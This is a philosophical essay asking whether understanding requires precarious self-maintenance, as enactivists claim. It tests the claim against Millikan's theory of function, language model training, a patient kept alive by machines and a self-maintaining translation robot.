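The problem with the enactive argument is its premise that only precarious self-maintenance gives a system norms of its own. The other premise is that things can mean something to a system only if it has such norms. "Norms of its own" could mean the conditions a system must keep meeting in order to go on existing. The first premise is then true more or less by definition, but the second becomes the claim that nothing means anything to a system unless its existence is at stake, which is very close to what enactivists wanted to prove. If the phrase instead means standards by which the system itself can get things right or wrong, it is plausible that meaning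 requires them, but enactivists then need evidence that only self-maintenance can supply them.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on autopoiesis and on the work of the biologist Robert Rosen and the philosopher Mark Bickhard to argue that no purely computational process can generate "intrinsic normativity". Its reason is that computation is "observer-assigned", meaning that whether something is computing depends on how someone interprets it. Even if this is right about computation, a computer also has currents and voltages that are there whether or not anyone interprets them. And if someone interpreted a cell's chemistry as a computation, the cell wouldn't lose its norms. So the argument shows at most that computing doesn't by itself give a machine norms, and the machine might still get them in some other way.

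### Falling downstairs and forgetting the umbrella

Kenneth Aizawa, one of the critics of the Otto's notebook argument, makes a version of this charge in *The Enactivist Revolution* (2014). He argues that some enactivists use "cognition" for what other people call behaviour. Cognitive scientists have traditionally regarded behaviour as the thing to explain and cognition as one of its causes inside the organism. If enactivists use "cognition" to mean the behaviour itself, they are studying something else.

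His main example is a definition that Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed in 2004. They distinguish interactions with the surroundings that change an organism's internal state from those that change the surroundings or the organism's relation to them. A system is cognitive, on their definition, if and only if interactions of the first kind trigger interactions of the second kind in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint", which roughly means that the result is good for the system. They accept that falling downstairs is cognitive if the fall makes the person's muscles tense in a way that limits the damage.

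Aizawa thinks most cognitive scientists would deny that falling downstairs is ever a cognitive process. He also describes a woman, Jane, who sees clouds and thinks it looks like rain. She considers taking an umbrella but decides she has too much to carry, and she gets drenched. By the definition, her thinking wasn't cognitive because the outcome was bad for her, though the same thoughts would have counted as cognitive if the rain had held off.

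Bourgine and Stewart can reply that they were introducing a technical term, which they acknowledge departs from ordinary usage. Aizawa doesn't object to that, but he does object when Stewart goes on to use a similar definition to identify cognition with life and declare the mind-matter problem solved in principle. Giving "cognition" a new meaning doesn't help answer the traditional questions of how beliefs and decisions can cause actions and why there is any experience at all.

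Aizawa describes his aim as clarification and points out that many enactivists don't define cognition as behaviour. But other critics have found the same habit elsewhere. Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, notes that Thompson explicitly defines cognition as sense-making, and worries that if every bacterium already has a mind in some sense, we no longer have an explanation of how minds arose from living things without them. Lee's *What is cognitive about plant cognition* mentions Frederick Adams's similar complaint that people who call plants, slime moulds and bacteria cognitive are changing the subject.

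A definition can still be good if there are independent reasons for it. There seem to be four ways an enactivist could support the claim that only self-maintenance provides norms.

### Every mind we know of is alive

Barandiaran and Moreno remark that all the systems we take to be genuinely cognitive are living beings. This is some evidence that minds need life. But the minds we know of also all evolved, have brains full of feedback loops, and consist of cells. If these properties always occur together, we can't tell from the known minds which of them matters.

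To separate the properties, we need cases that have some and lack others. An oak tree maintains itself and evolved, but it has no brain and can't follow an argument, so self-maintenance isn't sufficient for understanding. A case that tests whether self-maintenance is necessary is harder to find. Stones and pocket calculators don't maintain themselves and don't understand, but they also can't explain anything or draw varied inferences, which is enough to account for their lack of understanding. Language models can do a good deal of this without being alive, so they would be a useful test if we could agree on whether they understand. We can't conclude that they don't understand from the fact that they aren't alive, since the dispute is about whether understanding requires life. We also can't just assume that they do understand.

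Generalisations of this kind have failed before. Until inventors built the first calculating machines in the seventeenth century, everything that could add was alive, so every observation would have supported the conclusion that addition requires life.

Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* raises a different difficulty in a debate about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has explored the idea that consciousness depends on properties of living things. Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If the same is true of the properties that understanding depends on, finding them in living things would not show that a machine must lack them.

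### Could norms come from somewhere else?

Enactivists could instead try to show that design, training and natural selection all fail to provide norms, which would leave self-maintenance as the obvious candidate.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the strongest alternative in the 1980s. Roughly, she holds that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals leave descendants, so the function of a heart is to pump. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function because of its ancestry, which is why we can call it defective. Millikan's account therefore provides a standard that a thing can fail to meet, and this standard doesn't depend on a designer or on whether meeting it keeps the individual alive. The account easily handles the salmon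 that die after spawning, because earlier salmon left descendants by making the same journey.

Barandiaran and Moreno mention Millikan when they reject selection as a source of purpose. Apart from giving the example of choosing cars by colour, they argue that selection explains nothing about purpose unless we also know how the selected feature fits into the causal organisation of the system. Millikan's supporters could accept this requirement, since we know how the heart's pumping fits into the organisation of an animal.

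A better objection is that Millikan's account makes function depend on the past. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of a bacterium. The copy swims towards sugar and will die if it doesn't find any. It has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account none of its parts has a function and nothing in it can malfunction. On the enactive account, it needs sugar from the moment it exists. The enactive answer seems better here, though Millikan's seems better for the salmon. This is a good reason to think each account gets something right, but enactivists were trying to rule out the alternative.

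Some enactivists themselves appeal to natural selection. Froese (2014) reviews *Radicalizing Enactivism*, in which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic minds have no content, meaning that nothing in them could be true or false. Hutto and Myin modify Millikan's theory but keep the idea that natural selection explains why a creature's responses are directed at some things and not others. Froese, who defends autopoiesis, objects that they call basic minds "interest-driven" without explaining what an organism or an interest is. That criticism is fair, but a theory of selection may still be right about where some norms come from even if it needs a theory of organisms to complete it.

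Training may be enough like selection to provide norms too. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider theories in the tradition of Millikan's, which require representations to come from a process of selection. They argue that language model training meets this requirement.

A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about singular and plural from models' internal activity made the models worse at choosing the verb. Training presumably kept the mechanism that carries this information because it reduced errors. If so, Millikan's approach implies that the mechanism is supposed to respond to the subject of the sentence, and that it malfunctions if it responds to "cabinet" instead. The model would then have a standard of correctness, even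 though failing to meet it does the model no harm.

Unlike evolution, training usually adjusts a single network instead of copying the most successful members of a population. This probably doesn't matter much, because in both cases the mechanism is there as a result of what it did. It is harder to say exactly which standard training creates. Philosophers have long argued over whether the visual system of a frog that snaps at small dark moving things is for detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things. Evolution favoured frogs that detected all of these at once. Similarly, the mechanism in the language model could be for following the subject or for making "are" more likely.

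Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to choose the second answer just because engineers trained the model to predict tokens. The goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. But we can avoid the fallacy and still not know which standard is right, so this approach to norms has a serious problem of its own.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the comparison between training and growth. It argues that training only changes the weights on a fixed physical base to reduce an error measure that people chose, whereas an organism constructs itself and has its own drive. The paper is about consciousness, but its objection could also apply to understanding.

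The objection describes a real difference, though organisms didn't choose what natural selection would reward either. It shows that training isn't a source of intrinsic norms, if "intrinsic" means that they come from self-construction. But we can't reject training as a source of the norms that understanding needs unless we already know that those norms must be intrinsic in this sense. So using the objection to eliminate rivals brings back the circularity that this strategy was meant to avoid.

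### Does self-maintenance explain relevance and error?

An inference to the best explanation would avoid the circularity, because it starts from something both sides can observe. Animals are good at picking out what matters in a situation, and for decades machines were bad at it. *Enactive artificial intelligence* cites Di Paolo's judgement that, although robots had improved, "something fundamental is still missing" for solving the problem of meaning. If the missing element was a stake in their own survival, that would explain the difference.

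This argument is weak in that it depends on the difference continuing. If Froese is right that language models have largely overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, self-maintenance has much less left to explain. Enactivists can still say that self-maintenance explains how animals came to notice what matters. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out other ways of coming to notice what matters.

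Self-maintenance is also supposed to explain how a system can be mistaken. But what is good for a system and what is true can come apart. Suppose a deer hears rustling in the bushes, and one rustle in 50 is a wolf. Running away costs 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a wolf costs the equivalent of 1,000. A deer that always stays loses an average of

1,000 / 50 = 20

units per rustle, while a deer that always runs loses 1. So running is the right policy for staying alive, and by the standard of self-maintenance the deer makes no mistake in running every time. But if it runs because it takes each rustle to be a wolf, it is mistaken 49 times out of 50.

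An enactivist could say that the deer is responding to the risk of a wolf, and that the risk is real every time. This may be the best description of the deer, but a person who understands the situation can distinguish "there is a wolf" from "it is worth running". If they run and then learn that the noise was a blackbird, they can admit they were wrong about the wolf and still insist that running was sensible. Self-maintenance gives us a standard for judging the running but not the belief.

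Enactivists who connect language with social interaction have a better answer, because a community can have standards for what counts as a true report. But those standards come from the community's practice of making and correcting reports, and whether a machine can follow that practice is a different question from whether it has a metabolism.

### Water and jade

The most promising way to support the premise may be to treat it as a scientific identity. "Water is H₂O" isn't circular, because people could recognise water long before anyone knew its composition. Chemists then discovered that burning hydrogen produces water, and that an electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen. The identity explained these results, which gives us good reason to say that a liquid with a different composition isn't water, even if it looks and tastes like it.

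An enactivist could similarly propose that understanding is a form of sense-making. If the proposal explained enough, its success would be evidence for this constitutive claim, and could justify concluding that a system which only behaves as though it understands does not understand.

We would first need a way to identify understanding without mentioning self-maintenance, just as people could identify water without knowing any chemistry. *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* observes that researchers agree on which topics belong to cognitive science, such as perception, memory, decision-making and language, even though they disagree about what cognition is, so there is some common ground to start from. In the working account, we also identify understanding by what people can do.

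The proposed identity would then have to explain the facts about these things, including how cases differ. Self-maintenance alone doesn't explain them, because an oak can maintain itself for centuries without understanding anything, and a healthy woman who speaks no Welsh maintains herself just as well as her Welsh-speaking neighbour does.

Barandiaran and Moreno's version does better, because they identify cognition with patterns of neural activity that preserve one another, and learning Welsh would change those patterns. But the way the patterns are organised seems to explain what a Welsh speaker can do. Adding that they would decay if she stopped using them doesn't obviously explain anything more about her Welsh. Still, the claim that cognition is identical to these patterns is an untested hypothesis that could be right.

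Understanding may also be more like jade than water. In the nineteenth century, chemical analysis showed that the name "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people kept calling both jade. Perhaps understanding similarly has one basis in animals and another in some machines.

The philosopher Fred Keijzer questions our intuitive judgements about what is cognitive and proposes that the cognitive sciences study how living systems maintain themselves. He coins the term "cobolism" for the ways in which a living thing uses structures, processes and outside events to keep its metabolism going. This could be a fruitful field, and Keijzer is open about choosing its subject matter, but choosing to study living things doesn't show that other things can't understand.

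### Do functionalists do the same?

Enactivists can in turn accuse functionalists of assuming their conclusion. Yetman openly states the functionalist assumption, saying that a system that replicates cognitive processes has cognitive processes, "at least given some kind of functionalism". If understanding is defined by performance and inner organisation, then a machine with the right kind of both understands. This conclusion depends on a definition as much as the enactivist's does. The working account, which defines understanding as an ability to explain, infer and deal with new cases, is open to the same objection.

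The two definitions also lead people to look at different evidence. A functionalist will want to know how a model does on unfamiliar problems and what happens inside it, while an enactivist will want to know what keeps it running. Millière and Buckner point out that background assumptions determine which evidence counts as relevant. This helps explain why neither side is much impressed by the other's evidence.

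Still, I think it would be wrong to call the positions equal.

The functionalist's definition starts from the abilities people already use to decide whether a child understands fractions. It also leaves open whether a particular machine understands. BERT failed once researchers removed a misleading clue, and Block's lookup table performs perfectly but fails because of how it is organised. By contrast, a definition that requires metabolism rules out computers before anyone tests them.

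An enactivist can reasonably reply that teachers never check a child's metabolism because it is never in doubt. Ordinary practice shows that we use abilities to test for understanding, but it doesn't show that nothing else is needed. A perfect forgery of a banknote will buy whatever a real one will, but it still isn't money, because of where it came from. Perhaps understanding also depends on something that performance and organisation don't reveal. Functionalists therefore need an argument that understanding is more like being able to swim than like being legal tender. Ordinary practice gives them a better starting point than enactivists have, but it doesn't establish their claim that abilities and organisation are enough.

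### A patient whom machines keep alive

Imagine a conscious woman in intensive care. One machine pumps and oxygenates her blood, another cleans it, and a tube feeds her through a vein. Nurses control her temperature. She can do nothing to keep herself alive, but she does the crossword and argues with visitors about the news, and she clearly understands both.

iCog's *Enactivism computation and autonomy*, a blog post on the enactive view of computers, explains that computers fail the test of precariousness partly because they typically rely on their makers for maintenance. The woman relies on her doctors in much the same way. So if relying on others for maintenance were enough to rule out understanding, she wouldn't understand the crossword.

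Enactivists can correctly reply that her cells still rebuild themselves. The machines supply oxygen and food, and enactivists have always allowed an autonomous system to depend on outside supplies. But then her cells are now doing the self-maintenance, with very little help from the woman as a whole, and the cells of someone in a deep coma do it too. It is hard to see how a liver cell's need for glucose could set the standard that makes her answer to 14 across wrong.

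Barandiaran and Moreno could say that the norms for her thinking come from self-sustaining patterns in her brain, since they hold that the mind maintains its own organization, distinct from the body's. That gives the right result, because the machines haven't replaced those patterns. But then the norms don't come from keeping her body alive.

Another possible reply is that she acquired her norms earlier in life, when she did keep herself alive. Her understanding would then depend on her history, as it would on Millikan's account, and would not require self-maintenance now.

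We can extend the example by imagining tiny machines that replace each worn-out protein in her neurons, so that the cells no longer have to. The neurons fire exactly as before, and she finishes the crossword. If she no longer understands, an enactivist has to explain what she has lost, even though nothing she says or does has changed. If she still understands, then understanding doesn't require even her brain cells to maintain themselves. This version is far-fetched, so our intuitions about it are weaker evidence. The hospital case is realistic, but it refutes only the claim that a whole organism must keep itself alive to understand. Neither version shows whether self-maintenance is sufficient for understanding.

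### A robot with two unrelated programs

The robot example tests whether the proposed condition is sufficient for understanding. The robot patrols a warehouse and heads for its charger whenever its battery falls below 20%. The computer that controls it also runs a program that translates letters from Portuguese. The two programs share a battery but otherwise don't affect each other.

Enactivists disagree about whether such a robot could be autonomous. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts strong views, which tie autonomy to metabolism and tend to exclude present machines, with softer ones that allow artificial forms of self-maintenance. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism" and thinks one of them might allow some robots to be alive. The strictest sense requires a system to budget its energy and balance its energy exchanges in a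 sufficiently complex way. A robot with a single rule about its battery would presumably fail that test.

Being a computer doesn't necessarily prevent a system from being autonomous in the enactive sense. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) describe a thermostat whose sensor is in one house and whose heater is in another. The sensor affects the heater, but the heater doesn't affect the sensor. Putting both in the same house completes a loop, because the heater warms the air around the sensor. They argue that a physical Turing machine can form a similar loop with its surroundings, and so meet the enactive criteria of closure and self-determination. They also suggest that engineers could design one that was precarious.

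Wheeler thinks Thompson's theory allows for a robot of this kind. Thompson says that nervous systems and insect colonies are autonomous but not autopoietic, so it seems that a robot could make sense of things without producing its own material boundary. Wheeler adds that, on Thompson's account, the robot's purposes would still come from outside it. He also finds passages where Thompson appears to treat autopoiesis as necessary, and he doubts that the material boundary helps explain anything about cognition that autonomy and adaptivity don't already explain.

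Suppose engineers give the warehouse robot circuits that decay unless it keeps them charged and repaired, and that this satisfies the softer enactivists. The robot now maintains itself and translates Portuguese. If the translation program didn't understand Portuguese before, it is hard to believe that it does now. Every translation would stay the same if a caretaker took over the charging and repairs. So self-maintenance isn't sufficient for understanding, even in a machine that is also good with language.

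An enactivist should reply that the robot's self-maintenance has to be connected with its use of language, but it is hard to say how. If the translations only have to pay for the electricity, a translation service with a bank account would qualify. If each act of understanding has to help the system survive, the patient doesn't understand her crossword. An intermediate condition might be that the system learned its language in the course of keeping itself going. People meet this condition, and the robot doesn't. But the condition is about how the system learned, so a machine could meet it and then carry on in storage or under a caretaker's supervision, without needing to maintain itself any longer.

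Since the robot maintains itself, it can't show whether a system without self-maintenance could understand. We would need to look again at the patient, or at machines that aren't built to maintain themselves.

### Is the dispute about a word?

Aizawa marks the traditional and enactive senses of "cognition" with different subscripts so that people don't argue while meaning different things by the word. We can do something similar by dropping the word "understanding". Suppose an enactivist and a functionalist agree on which new problems a particular model can and can't solve, which mechanisms inside it explain this, and that it doesn't maintain itself. They may then disagree only about which of these facts the word "understanding" should describe.

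This wouldn't make the enactivist's research pointless. *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (Colaço, 2022) defends research on plants without insisting that they have cognition. Similarly, we could learn a lot from comparing cells with language models even if we never agreed on what to call the results.

The dispute is about more than the meaning of "understand" if self-maintenance makes a detectable difference. An enactivist might predict that systems without it will always be poor at some specific task, such as noticing which unexpected event matters in an unfamiliar place, however much training they get. The prediction would have to name the task in advance, because otherwise someone could respond to any machine's success by saying that the task had never required real understanding.

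A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train two groups of robots with identical networks, bodies and numbers of trials. In one group, a robot that let its energy run low would permanently lose some of its circuits. In the other, the researchers would protect the circuits but give the robots the same information about their energy through an ordinary training signal. They would then restore any lost circuits and test both groups on something unrelated to energy, such as following spoken directions through an unfamiliar building.

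If both groups did equally well, the threat of damage would seem to add nothing beyond the information. If the precarious robots consistently did better, self-maintenance would help to produce understanding in a way that functionalists hadn't expected. This would show only a causal link, because the protected robots might catch up with more training. But a series of such results, in which self-maintenance explained which systems could cope with new cases, could eventually justify identifying understanding with self-maintenance, as we identify water with H₂O.

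Hospital patients could provide another kind of evidence. If understanding depends on the body's present self-regulation, patients should understand less as machines take over more of that regulation, even after accounting for sedation and illness. Functionalists would predict no such effect as long as the brain kept working normally.

Functionalists also risk being wrong, because they expect two systems with the same relevant organisation to keep matching each other on new tasks, whether or not they maintain themselves. If such systems kept diverging according to whether they maintained themselves, functionalists would have to admit that their description of the organisation was incomplete or that organisation wasn't enough.

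Some enactivists may answer that a system without self-maintenance could match us at every task and still not understand. No experiment on the system's abilities could then count against their view. They might mean that the system would have no experience, which is a substantive claim about consciousness. If they don't mean that, and self-maintenance is the only thing they can name that the system would lack, the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "understand".
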